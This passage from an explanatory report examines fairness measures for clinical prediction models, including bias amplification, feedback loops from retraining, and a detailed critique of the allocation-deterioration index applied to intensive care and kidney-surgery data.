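This amplification may not be harmful. A hospital would use these scores to offer patients extra support after discharge, so Black patients would receive more of that support because of the wider gap. LACE missed 63% of Black patients' readmissions and 72% of White patients'. Wang, Weiner and colleagues suggest that disadvantaged patients may put off or skip care they need. If so, the recorded gap is too small, and the amplified one could be closer to the true difference in need.

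The study also tested a more detailed model from the agency that runs Medicare. Retraining it on local data cut the Black–White difference in false alarms from 11 to 4 percentage points in Maryland and from 13 to 8 in Florida.

Zero amplification doesn't show that a model is fair. Like any comparison with recorded outcomes, the measure leaves out cases that staff failed to record. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this, and note that one could call a model with no amplification necessarily unfair when its training data contain past injustice.

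A model with zero amplification can still make very unequal mistakes across groups. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but at all realistic cut-offs the share of people it wrongly labelled high-risk differed greatly by race. Positive and negative amplification values can also cancel out when an analyst averages over many outcomes.

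Measured amplification also depends heavily on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model choose pronouns for people in various occupations. Amplification was +0.137 when the baseline was an equal split between "he" and "she", and −0.125 when it was American labour statistics. Amplification can also vary a lot between training runs of equally accurate models. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend error bars, but 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed reported a result without any.

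### A narrower gap in unexplained knee pain

Training can also narrow a gap that clinical practice has left open. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than White patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the standard grade, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations, misses damage inside the knee.

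To compare these explanations, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' pain directly from their X-rays. They used data on 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations of the other 1,295.

Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average, on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 among patients with the same score from the network. The grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference and the network's score for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the difference by income (32% against 16% for the grade) and by education (30% against 8%). The network reduced what this report calls the severity gap at equal scores, with reported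 pain as the measure of severity.

The training label made this possible. A network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have learned to reproduce them, including whatever they leave out. Training on patients' pain reports let the network learn other features of the X-ray that matter to patients. Every participant answered the questionnaire, so the label also didn't depend on a doctor deciding whom to test.

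Pain reports also reflect causes outside the knee, so the network could have inferred race from the image and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. But it still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, and within racial groups it did so better than the grade. This makes that explanation less likely, although the researchers couldn't identify which features the network used.

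The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the radiologists' grade did, and those trained on diverse samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much. The grade counts as 1 on this scale, so about two-thirds of the improvement over it (2.6 of 3.9) depended on having Black patients in the training data, though changing the label was useful even without them.

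The possible effect on care is large. In a simulation, knees with severe pain and severe damage counted as eligible for replacement surgery. Using the network's score instead of the grade to measure damage, with the same number of knees counted as severely damaged, doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The study did not show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network also predicted individuals' pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade.

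### Race as a feature in emergency admission models

The admission model that Licoppe and colleagues trained on Boston emergency visits used a very different label, the decision staff had made. Adding race as a feature left the model's overall accuracy unchanged but lowered the average scores of Black and Hispanic patients. The effect on who gets flagged is larger than one would expect from those averages. The shares in this table are calculated from the error rates the paper reports for each group.

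| Held-out visits | White patients | Black patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted by staff | 43.5% | 28.4% | 15.1 |
| Flagged by the model without race | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
| Flagged by the model with race | 38.6% | 17.4% | 21.2 |

The gap in flagged visits was 0.7 points narrower than the gap in recorded outcomes when the model left out race, and 6.1 points wider when it included race. Adding race widened the gap in average scores by 5.0 points, but the cut-off enlarged the difference, so the gap in flagged visits widened by 6.8 points.

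Accuracy did not reveal the change because two kinds of error offset each other. The model correctly flagged 43.2% of the Black patients whom staff had admitted, down from 53.5%, so it missed about 735 more admissions. It also raised about 775 fewer false alarms for Black patients, so its accuracy for them rose slightly. For Hispanic patients, the share of admissions it caught fell from 48.9% to 38.9%.

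Licoppe and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for the shifts. They trained both versions 50 times, with matched starting values, so that random differences between training runs would average out. When they shuffled the race labels before making predictions, the shifts almost disappeared. They also duplicated records until every racial group was as large as the White group. Average scores still rose by 3.2 points for White patients, but fell by 1.5 points for Black patients and 3.0 points for Hispanic patients. Unequal group sizes therefore don't explain the whole pattern, although duplicating records adds no new information about the smaller groups.

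A likely reason is that race helps predict whom staff admitted, after accounting for age, vital signs and main complaint. Including race may therefore make the scores match the label more closely, but it may also carry more of the past difference in admissions into new decisions. Licoppe and colleagues warn of missed or delayed admissions for Black and Hispanic patients. Those harms would follow if the past admissions were necessary, but the records can't establish that they were. Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out of models based on how disease works in the body unless developers have first evaluated the effect of including it.

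### Feedback through retraining

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's effects enter the hospital's records. Suppose the Boston hospital adopted the version with race and staff admitted exactly the patients it flagged. With similar patients the following year, the records would show an admission gap of 21.2 points instead of 15.1. A second model that reproduced those records faithfully would have zero amplification. An auditor who used the records as the baseline would find no induced inequality, because the six points that the first model added would already be embedded in them.

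*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several feedback loops. In an outcome loop, a decision based on a prediction changes the outcome used in later training. In a sampling loop, decisions reduce the number of people from a group in the data, and in extreme cases the group disappears from it. As a group shrinks, its variance would also grow, so the model's predictions for the remaining members would tend to get worse.

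When a model's predictions affect who receives care, they also change the records used to retrain it, which can raise or lower a group's apparent risk. Suppose 200 patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without extra care, and a model assigns monitored beds to 100 of them in group A and 40 in group B. If a monitored bed prevents half of the deteriorations, the next records will contain 150 deteriorations in group A and 180 in group B. Group A now looks healthier because it received more care, and a retrained model would tend to favour group B.

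If the beds instead help staff notice deterioration without preventing it, the records change in the other direction. If staff record every case in a monitored bed and half of the cases elsewhere, the database has 150 cases in group A and 120 in group B, although the groups are equally ill. The gap comes from the first model's unequal allocation of beds, but it looks like a difference in need.

The next allocation depends on how the hospital uses the new scores. Sharing the 140 beds in proportion to recorded cases would give group A about 78 and group B about 62, so the gap would shrink. But if the new model had little information besides group, it would score everyone in group A above everyone in group B, and giving beds to the highest-scoring people first would give group A all 140.

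*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a model retrained on data collected while an old model guides care estimates risk with the old model in use. Doctors usually want to know the risk under ordinary care without it. Analysts could correct for the old model's influence if they knew which treatments it had prompted, but hospitals often can't record this, and most British healthcare settings lack the necessary digital systems.

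The alternative is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the scores. Their records provide a baseline that the model hasn't altered, but these patients go without a tool that may benefit them. A hold-out set large enough for the whole hospital may still include too few patients from some groups. For instance, a hold-out set of 5% of the Stanford intensive care stays that Röösli and colleagues used would include only about 18 stays by Black patients.

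## The allocation-deterioration method for comparing severity at equal scores

Error rates, calibration and bias amplification all compare a model with recorded outcomes, so anything missing from the records also affects these measures. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 63 fairness measures, 48 of which depend on recorded outcomes. It advises using other measures when those outcomes may reflect unequal access to care. But most of the alternatives compare the share of patients a model flags in each group, and a perfectly accurate model can fail that test if one group is sicker.

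Wu and colleagues instead use a clinical reading to compare how ill each group's patients are at the same score. Their method generalises the comparison of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues made for the care-management algorithm. It needs each patient's group, score and reading, but not the label.

The method can also detect a model that ranks patients well within each group but scores everyone in group B too low. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A simplified metric to streamline between-group fairness assessment for predictive models* that measures of ranking within groups miss this kind of problem.

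Wu and colleagues call the model's score, which runs from 0 to 1, the allocation index. The model need not have been designed for allocation. For example, a clinic could use predictions of heart disease among people with diabetes to decide whom to see first. The deterioration index measures how far a group's readings lie beyond a normal limit, so despite its name, it describes how ill the group is, not whether anyone is getting worse.

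### From blood tests to a deterioration index

The simplest version is the share of the group with a reading at or above the limit:

deterioration index = share of patients with reading ≥ limit

The paper uses a normal creatinine range of 0.74 to 1.35 mg/dL for men and 0.59 to 1.04 for women, so an analyst comparing the sexes needs a separate limit for each. In the paper's example, one group of three patients has readings of 0.8, 0.78 and 10, and another has 0.8, 0.78 and 1.36. With a limit of 1.35, the index is 1/3 for both groups, although a reading of 10 is far worse than one of 1.36.

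The k-step version takes this into account. It divides the range between the limit and the highest possible reading into k steps of equal width, and gives each step a weight:

deterioration index = w(1) × share in step 1 + … + w(k) × share in step k

step width = (highest possible reading − limit) ÷ k, rounded up to a whole number

The weights add up to 1, and the analyst gives more weight to worse readings. The calculation amounts to assigning each patient the weight of her step, or zero if her reading is below the limit, and averaging these values. The example uses two steps, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

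| | Readings 0.8, 0.78, 10 | Readings 0.8, 0.78, 1.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Share at or above 1.35 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Step of the abnormal reading | Second (weight 0.7) | First (weight 0.3) |
| Two-step index | 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.233 | 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.100 |

Wu and colleagues print 0.21 and 0.09 because they round the one-third to 0.3 before multiplying.

The example works only if the highest possible reading is between 10 and about 17. If it is 10, each step is 5 wide and the second begins at 6.35. Elsewhere the paper gives creatinine a range of 0 to 50, which would make each step 25 wide. Both abnormal readings would then fall in the first step, and both groups would have an index of 0.100. Using more steps solves this. With the 20 steps Wu and colleagues use in their analyses, a range up to 50 gives steps 3 wide, and a reading of 10 falls in the third.

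The paper describes the index as running from 0 to 1, but the k-step version can't exceed the largest weight, which is usually small with 20 steps. An index of 0.05 therefore means little on its own and is informative only when compared between groups.

### Density estimation and its two problems

An analyst could get the share in each step by counting patients. Wu and colleagues instead use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each patient's reading and averages the curves:

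estimated density at v = (1 ÷ nh) × sum over patients of K((v − patient's reading) ÷ h)

Here n is the number of patients, K is the bell curve, and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. The share of patients in a step is the area under the averaged curve across that step. In a small group, smoothing keeps the estimate from depending too heavily on which patients are in the sample. For instance, if none of 30 patients had a severe reading, the estimated probability of one is still above zero.

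But clinical readings have limits, and Colbrook, Botev and colleagues (2018) point out in *Kernel Density Estimation with Linked Boundary Conditions* that a bell curve puts some probability outside the possible range however small the bandwidth. For the highest creatinine readings of non-White patients in MIMIC-III, Wu and colleagues' search selected a bandwidth of 1.0. At that bandwidth, a man with a normal reading of 0.8 has 21% of his curve below zero, which is impossible for a reading. Another 29% lies above 1.35, so the estimate counts him as 29% abnormal.

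The index counts only the amount above the normal limit, so the 29% affects it directly and the 21% does not. Patients with readings just above the limit cross it in the other direction, but this cancels the error only if there are about as many of them.

Colbrook and colleagues list kernels that stay inside the range, correction terms, and transformations that stretch the range to an unlimited scale before smoothing as remedies for the edge of the range. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes a classical alternative, discarding the part of each patient's curve that falls outside the range and scaling up the rest. In the creatinine example, this would make the index worse by raising the man's abnormal share from 29% to 37%, because it corrects for the edge at zero but not for the normal limit.

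Counts cause a different problem. When Wu and colleagues smoothed the number of chronic conditions among White patients, their search selected a bandwidth of 0.0526. This produces a narrow spike at each whole number, and half of the spike at 3 lies to the left of 3. If 30 of 100 patients have exactly three conditions and 20 have more, half of the patients have at least three, but the area to the right of 3 is only 35%.

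They solve this by moving the limit left until the density is practically zero, in this case to about 2.6. The area then includes the whole spike and gives the correct 50%. The limit can't move past the next lower count, so patients with two conditions are not included.

Wu and colleagues present this adjustment as a fix for both problems, but their published pseudocode changes the limit only for counts. For a continuous reading such as creatinine, the pseudocode's last check restores the original limit. An analyst who followed it exactly would still count the man with a normal reading as 29% abnormal.

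For counts, the analyst could skip the bell curves. Huang, Sippel and Fung (2020) note in *Consistent second-order discrete kernel smoothing using dispersed Conway-Maxwell-Poisson kernels* that the observed share of each count approaches the true share as the sample grows, even without smoothing. For small samples, they recommend smoothing with kernels that put probability only on whole numbers. In their simulations with 20 observations, the average squared error was roughly 5 to 11 times smaller with these kernels than with the observed shares. That error covers the whole distribution, so smoothing may help less when the analyst only needs the share above a limit.

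### From scores to a curve

The allocation-deterioration curve shows a group's deterioration index at each score. Few patients have exactly the same score, so Wu and colleagues take evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and, at each one, include every patient within a small distance l:

x − l ≤ patient's score < x + l

If l is 0.05, the point at 0.70 describes patients with scores from 0.65 up to 0.75. The procedure calculates the index if there are enough of these patients, and otherwise leaves a gap in the curve. A wider window gives a steadier estimate but combines patients whose scores differ more. If group B's patients are mostly near the top of a window and group A's near the bottom, group B may look sicker there even if patients with identical scores are equally ill.

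The analyst draws one curve for each group. The vertical distance between the curves is the severity gap at each score. If group B's curve is higher, group B's patients have to be sicker than group A's to get the same score.

To summarize each curve in one number, Wu and colleagues calculate the area under it with Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through three neighbouring points. For three evenly spaced points:

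area = (spacing ÷ 3) × (first height + 4 × middle height + last height)

Suppose a hospital gives monitored beds to patients who score at least 0.6, and the curves have these heights:

| Score | Deterioration index, A | Deterioration index, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| **Area from 0.6 to 1.0** | **0.080** | **0.100** |

Wu and colleagues see no need to fill gaps in the curves, because the method compares two groups in the same dataset. That works if both curves cover the same scores. But if too few of group B's patients score near 1.0 to give a point there, and the analyst adds up only the available area, group B's area covers only scores from 0.6 to 0.8 and falls to about 0.039. Group B then looks half as ill as group A, although it is sicker at every score where both have a point. Restricting both curves to the shared range gives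 areas of 0.030 for group A and 0.039 for group B, which correctly shows group B as sicker.

### The two inequality formulas

The first formula measures the inequality embedded in a dataset. It compares patients from groups P1 and P2 who received the resource, such as a place in intensive care or an operation, and doesn't involve a model:

embedded inequality = d(P1) ÷ d(P2) − 1

Here d is the deterioration index. If the two groups of three in the creatinine example had all received the resource, the formula would give 0.233 ÷ 0.100 − 1, or 133%. The first group's weighted index would be 133% higher than the second's, but this does not mean its patients would be 133% more likely to die. The figure depends on the weights, and would be 800% with 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. It also depends on the order of the groups, and reversing them would change +133% to −57%.

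The documentation for the method's software, *The Deterioration-Allocation Index*, applies the same calculation to simulated counts of chronic conditions for 100 women and 100 men. With a limit of three conditions, the one-cut-off index is 0.72 for the women and 0.42 for the men. The k-step values are 0.0546 and 0.0320, which give an inequality of 71%. In a very large sample generated by the same rule, about 66% of women and 50% of men would have three or more conditions, so chance accounts for much of the 71%.

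The second formula compares the areas under the two curves at or above the hospital's cut-off, τ:

inequality under the model = area(P1, scores ≥ τ) ÷ area(P2, scores ≥ τ) − 1

For group B compared with group A in the table of heights, this is 0.100 ÷ 0.080 − 1, or 25%. Wu and colleagues also calculate the ratio over the whole range of scores, which can reveal sick patients whose scores are too low to get them a bed.

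The ratio above the cut-off measures total inequality, although the paper calls it "induced". To estimate the model's own contribution, an analyst has to compare the ratio with the embedded inequality. If the group B patients whom doctors had previously given beds had an index 10% higher than group A's, and the difference under the model was 25%, this would suggest an increase of 15 percentage points.

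Even this comparison can mislead, because the formulas weight patients differently. The first averages over patients, while the second weights each part of the score range equally, however few patients are in it. Suppose both groups have group A's curve from the table, so the second formula gives zero. In group A, 80 of the 100 patients above the cut-off score about 0.6 and 20 score about 1.0, so their average index is 0.14. In group B, 50 patients are at each score, so the average is 0.20. If doctors had earlier given beds to the same 200 people, the first formula would give an embedded inequality of 43%. Subtracting one result from the other would suggest that the model had removed all of this inequality, even though the same patients received beds.

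A safer way to measure the model's contribution is to apply the first formula to the patients the doctors chose, then to those the model would choose. In this example, both results are 43%, so the change is zero.

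## What the method found in two intensive care databases, and how far it holds

Wu and colleagues applied their method to intensive care admissions in HiRID and to kidney surgery in MIMIC-III, after first testing it on data where they knew the right answer. They report that the women admitted in HiRID were sicker than the men, and that models for choosing surgical patients worsened racial inequality in three of eight comparisons.

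### Tests on relabelled men

The researchers drew a random 10% of HiRID, kept only the men and relabelled a random half of them as women, so the two halves should have been equally ill apart from chance. They did this ten times and calculated the embedded inequality for three readings from the first 24 hours after admission: the highest creatinine, the lowest creatinine and the highest ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. They then compared real women and men in ten random samples of 3,390 admissions. In the table, a positive number means that the women, or the men relabelled as women, looked sicker.

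| Reading | Relabelled men, average | Relabelled men, interval | Real women and men, average | Real women and men, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest creatinine | 4.4% | −8.3% to 13.0% | −7.9% | −20.7% to 3.4% |
| Lowest creatinine | 2.4% | −26.6% to 30.2% | 33.7% | 18.1% to 47.2% |
| Highest ALT | 3.3% | −15.7% to 18.2% | 9.3% | 1.8% to 19.7% |

The paper calls these 95% confidence intervals, but they seem to show how much single samples varied, not how uncertain the average is. For real women and men, the interval for highest creatinine includes zero even though the reported p-value is 0.02, which couldn't happen if the interval showed the average's uncertainty.

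None of the averages for relabelled men differed significantly from zero. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the averages were equal to zero, but a non-significant test can't establish that, and the p-value for highest creatinine was borderline at 0.066. The spread across samples is more informative than the averages, because it shows that an analyst with only one of these samples could have found a 30% inequality in lowest creatinine where none existed.

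The researchers also made the relabelled women's readings healthier in steps, up to an improvement of 50%. The inequality index fell steadily, with rank correlations between −0.974 and −0.993. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so it would be just as strong whether a 50% improvement lowered the index by 5% or by 80%. The index evidently moves in the right direction, but the paper's claim that it measures inequality in proportion to the true amount needs a different test.

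### Women and men in HiRID

Chance is unlikely to explain the 33.7% result, because that figure is an average over ten samples and the relabelled men averaged only 2.4%. The ALT result is less secure, because it is six points above the average for relabelled men and chance could produce a difference of that size.

The bigger problem is that the paper appears to swap the normal creatinine ranges for women and men in HiRID. It gives 65.4 to 119.3 micromoles per litre for women and 52.2 to 91.9 for men, but its range for men in MIMIC-III, 0.74 to 1.35 mg/dL, converts to 65.4 to 119.3 micromoles per litre. The preprint and the published conference paper both print the HiRID ranges in this order.

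The mistake may be only in the text. But if the analysis used the ranges as printed, it would have classed a creatinine reading of 60 as low in women, for whom it is normal, and as normal in men, for whom it is low. Women would then look sicker than they were on lowest creatinine. They would also look healthier than they were on highest creatinine, because a raised reading of 100 would count as normal for them. Both errors match the direction of the published results.

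It is also possible that the analysis used one range for everyone. If the software had applied different limits for each recorded sex, a man with a highest reading of 100 would have counted as healthy when relabelled as a woman and as abnormal otherwise. The two halves should then have looked very different, but they didn't, and Wu and colleagues say they used the same set-up for the real comparison. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a shared range would again make women look worse on lowest creatinine and better on highest.

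The authors' software might eventually settle this, but the documentation for the October 2025 release of *The Deterioration-Allocation Index* doesn't yet include the promised tutorials for replicating the HiRID and MIMIC studies. Until somebody reruns the comparison with the correct range for each sex, the 33.7% figure is poor evidence that women had to be sicker than men to get an intensive care bed.

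Lowest creatinine is also a strange measure of the need for intensive care. A low reading usually reflects low muscle mass, which can be a bad sign in a frail patient but doesn't indicate failing kidneys. The women looked slightly healthier than the men on highest creatinine, the more usual warning sign.

### Kidney surgery in MIMIC-III

For the second analysis, Wu and colleagues found 584 patients whose billing records listed a kidney operation, and selected 1,752 similar patients without one as controls. They selected 438 controls in the same way for 146 patients who had what the paper calls renal autotransplantation, in which a surgeon moves a patient's own kidney to another place in the body.

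The smaller group may have had a different operation. The main text gives these patients' procedure code as 55.69, but the appendix gives it as 55.61. In the American coding system of the time, 55.61 meant autotransplantation and 55.69 meant other kidney transplants, mainly from donors. All but one of the 146 patients had chronic kidney disease, so donor transplants seem more likely. The larger group includes patients with any code that begins with 55, so it should contain these 146, and the results for the two groups are not independent.

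Among patients who had any kidney operation, the creatinine index was 35.06% higher for non-White women than for White women, and 19.94% higher for non-White men than for White men. The paper also highlights a 46.57% difference between non-White men and White women, but that figure combines differences by race and sex. The researchers pooled women and men for the comparison with models, although they had earlier separated them because normal ranges differ by sex. The paper doesn't report which limit they used for the pooled group.

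They added another measure of severity, the number of chronic conditions from a list of 17, multiplied by 65 and divided by the patient's age. A 40-year-old with four conditions gets 6.5 and a 65-year-old with four gets 4. There is a case for adjusting for age this way, because having several chronic conditions at 40 is unusual. But if the non-White patients were younger, they would score as sicker than White patients with the same number of conditions.

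The researchers then trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both models predicted who had surgery from age, sex, chronic kidney disease, leukaemia, cirrhosis and infection. Their ranking accuracy was between 0.795 and 0.878. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation for surgery.

The table shows how much higher the index was for non-White patients than for White patients. The change is the inequality above the cut-off minus the embedded inequality.

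| Operation and severity measure | Model | Embedded inequality | Under the model, above the cut-off | Change in points | Under the model, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney operation, creatinine | Logistic regression | 29.10% | 37.58% | +8.48 | 16.17% |
| Any kidney operation, creatinine | Random forest | 29.10% | 22.15% | −6.95 | 30.21% |
| Any kidney operation, conditions | Logistic regression | 7.62% | 10.52% | +2.90 | −11.8% |
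| Any kidney operation, conditions | Random forest | 7.62% | 4.54% | −3.08 | 9.65% |
| Transplant, creatinine | Logistic regression | 16.08% | 9.13% | −6.95 | 14.73% |
| Transplant, creatinine | Random forest | 16.08% | 3.51% | −12.57 | 22.70% |
| Transplant, conditions | Logistic regression | 2.58% | 2.45% | −0.13 | −26.10% |
| Transplant, conditions | Random forest | 2.58% | 23.36% | +20.78 | 0.20% |

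Three of the eight comparisons show an increase and five show a decrease. The average change is an increase of 0.3 points. The paper describes all three increases as severe, including the one of 2.90 points. It describes the random forest's improvements as mostly very marginal, although one of them removed more than three-quarters of the embedded inequality.

The paper's text also doesn't always match its tables. The text says that logistic regression worsened inequality in three of four assessments, but the table shows two. The abstract says that the models produced "significant inequalities" of 2.45% to 43.2%, but the largest figure above the cut-off is 37.58%, and 43.2% doesn't appear in any table. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

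The claim that one model made inequality more than nine times worse is based on the rise from 2.58% to 23.36%. The multiple is so large mainly because the starting figure is close to zero. The increase is 20.78 percentage points, which would still be important if it were reliable.

Two results change sign when the calculation covers the whole range of scores. Under logistic regression, non-White patients above the cut-off had more age-adjusted conditions than White patients, but those below it had fewer, by enough to reverse the total. By this measure, White patients were the sicker group among those the model would turn away. The random forest's figure of 23.36% falls almost to zero over the whole curve.

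### Matching, features and chance

Subtracting the embedded inequality from the inequality above the cut-off doesn't isolate what a model added, because the two formulas weight patients differently. The two figures also cover different patients here, since the embedded figure describes those who had surgery, while the model's figure describes everyone who scored above 0.5, including controls. The models may also have recommended more or fewer operations than the surgeons performed, but the paper doesn't report how many patients scored above 0.5.

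Wu and colleagues say that they matched three controls to each surgical patient on ethnicity, sex and age, which hides any inequality in access to surgery. Suppose that 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White patients have equally bad kidney disease, and that surgeons operate on 100 of the White patients and 50 of the non-White patients. The matched sample would contain 300 controls for the White surgical patients and 150 for the non-White ones. A quarter of each group in the sample would then have had surgery, so the matching removes the twofold difference in access before anyone trains a model.

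The matching also doesn't seem to have worked as described. Men made up 50.2% of the patients who had kidney operations but 58.1% of their controls, and 56.8% of the transplant patients but 65.3% of their controls. Exact matching on sex would have made the shares equal within each pair of groups. The paper's tables of patient characteristics don't list ethnicity, so readers can't check whether matching on ethnicity worked better.

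The ratio of controls to surgical patients also affects the scores. In the transplant sample, 145 surgical patients and 157 controls had chronic kidney disease. A model that used only this diagnosis would give all of them a score of 0.48, just under the cut-off, and recommend surgery for nobody. With two controls for each surgical patient instead of three, the score would be about 0.58, and the model would recommend surgery for everyone with the disease. The real models had five more features, but many of their scores were probably close to 0.5, so small differences in age or recorded infections could determine who was selected.

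Those infections may not have been known before surgery. Billing diagnoses cover the whole hospital stay, so an infection that followed an operation could help the model "predict" that operation.

The choice of features could explain the gaps in creatinine more simply. The six features included whether a patient had chronic kidney disease but not how advanced it was. If the non-White patients with this diagnosis had worse kidneys on average, almost any model limited to these features would give similar scores to patients who were not equally ill. Adding a creatinine reading from before the decision would probably narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues tested two types of model with the same features, so we can't tell from their results how much of the inequality came from leaving creatinine out.

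The severity measure may also be wrong for some operations. High creatinine is a reasonable sign that someone needs a transplant. But the larger group ranges from biopsies to tumour removals, and a patient with kidney cancer can need surgery urgently while her creatinine is normal.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for the MIMIC-III results and doesn't report the number of non-White patients. In the cohort that Röösli and colleagues drew from the same database, 71.0% of patients were White. With that mix, about 42 of the 146 transplant patients would be non-White. If 70% of White and non-White patients alike had an abnormal reading, the simple version of the index would still give an inequality between −21% and 26% in 95% of samples of this size, by chance alone. The increase to 23.36% could therefore be noise, as could most of the other changes in the transplant group.

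"Non-White" also combines very different patients. In Röösli and colleagues' cohort, 13.7% of patients were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and 15.3% had another race or none recorded. If Wu and colleagues counted everyone not recorded as White as non-White, more than half of that group could be patients whose records contain little information about their race. Patients who arrive too ill to answer questions may be more likely to have no race recorded, which would make the group look sicker for reasons unrelated to race.

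### Infra-marginality

Even with perfect data and large groups, a difference between two groups in recipients' average severity wouldn't show that one group faced a stricter standard. Suppose a hospital operates on everyone with a severity of at least 5. Recipients in one group have severities of 5, 5, 9 and 9, and those in the other have 5, 5, 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5.25. With these severities as the index, the formula for embedded inequality gives 33%, although the hospital applied the same rule to everyone.

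Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Patients at the margin are close to the cut-off and would gain or lose a place if the standard changed. An average over all recipients also includes patients far above the cut-off, who would have had surgery under any plausible standard. The average therefore depends on how illness is distributed in each group as well as on the standard.

Conversely, the measured inequality can be zero even when the second group faces a much stricter rule. If the hospital required a severity of 7 from that group and its four recipients all had exactly 7, both averages would be 7.

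*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that the same problem affects the error rates many researchers use to test models for fairness. Its main example is a risk score for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Because the distributions of estimated risk differ between the two groups, a single cut-off produces different false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people detained among those who would not have reoffended.

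Forcing false positive rates to match can mean treating people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if the best cut-off for everyone were a 25% risk of violence, equalizing the rates would require cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The rates can also become equal because the predictions get worse. When the researchers gradually removed information from the scores of Black defendants, the rates became equal only once the scores ranked those defendants barely better than chance.

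Their argument assumes that the estimated risks are accurate. They warn that arrests are an imperfect record of crime. If the label is biased, a single cut-off can be unfair, and comparing people with scores near the cut-off would not reveal it.

The allocation-deterioration curve is less exposed to infra-marginality because it compares patients with similar scores. The embedded inequality, which is the baseline for all eight comparisons, is fully exposed. For example, even if surgeons applied the same standard to everyone within each operation, the 29.10% could arise because a larger share of non-White patients had transplants and a larger share of White patients had tumours removed.

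### Later work

Independent uses of the method are hard to find. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their catalogue of fairness measures, reports a search of publications from 2014 to October 2024. Its 126 references don't include the paper by Wu and colleagues. The search may have missed it because the search terms included "fairness", while Wu and colleagues mostly write about inequality.

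The weaknesses of the kidney study are common in the field. Matos and colleagues found that most fairness measures come without confidence intervals, even though the groups being compared often differ greatly in size. They also found that researchers may choose cut-offs with no clinical reason, as the kidney study seems to have done with its cut-off of 0.5.

Other researchers continue to propose new measures for allocation. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) adapts the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, to compare groups in predictions of when an event will happen. The paper evaluates whether allocation based on a model agrees with stated ethical principles, but it doesn't test the allocation-deterioration method.

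### A like-for-like comparison

A better study of kidney surgery would begin with everyone who could have had the operation in a given period, without matched controls. It would cover one type of operation at a time and use only information recorded before the decision. The analyst would divide the patients into ten groups, train the model on nine and score the tenth, and repeat until every patient had a score from a model trained without their record. The paper on the kidney study mentions ten-fold testing of this kind but doesn't say whether the scores behind its curves came from held-out patients.

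If surgeons operated on 584 of these patients, the analyst should also select the 584 patients with the highest model scores. The analyst then calculates the severity gap in each group, using the same measure and weights for both and the correct normal range for each sex. The difference between the two gaps is the induced inequality, with the surgeons' practice as the baseline.

She can use a bootstrap to estimate how much of this difference could be chance. She draws a new sample of the same size from her patients, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and repeats the whole analysis, including the training. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. All copies of a patient have to stay together in one of the ten parts, or the model would be tested on people it had trained on.

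The interval should be for the difference between the two gaps. Surgeons and the model will often choose the same people, so an unusually ill patient tends to affect both gaps, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Separate intervals for each gap could overlap widely even when the difference is clear.

The last comparison is between patients near the cut-off. Suppose the results on a severity scale from 0 to 10 were:

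| Average severity | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the surgeons chose | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone the model chose | 6.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| The model's choices just above the cut-off | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

If the bootstrap interval for the change of −0.4 ran from −0.7 to −0.1, the analyst could say that the model had narrowed the gap. Most of the remaining 0.6 comes from group B having more patients far above the cut-off, because the two groups are almost equally ill near it. If the gap in the bottom row were also 0.6, group B's patients would apparently still have to be sicker to get a place. The analyst should also make the same comparison just below the cut-off and among the lowest scores, to look for seriously ill patients the model missed.

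The surgeons' margin is harder to find because they don't write down a score. The analyst could use the records to estimate each patient's chance of being chosen and compare patients whose chances were similar, but surgeons also act on factors that aren't in the records. Threshold tests of the surgeons' standard need assumptions about those factors.

HiRID can't support this design for admissions because it includes no patients who were refused intensive care. MIMIC-III could support a version for surgery among patients already in intensive care. For transplants, though, with 146 operations, the interval would probably be too wide to tell whether the model had increased or reduced the inequality.

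## Tracing gaps in outcomes and predictions along causal pathways

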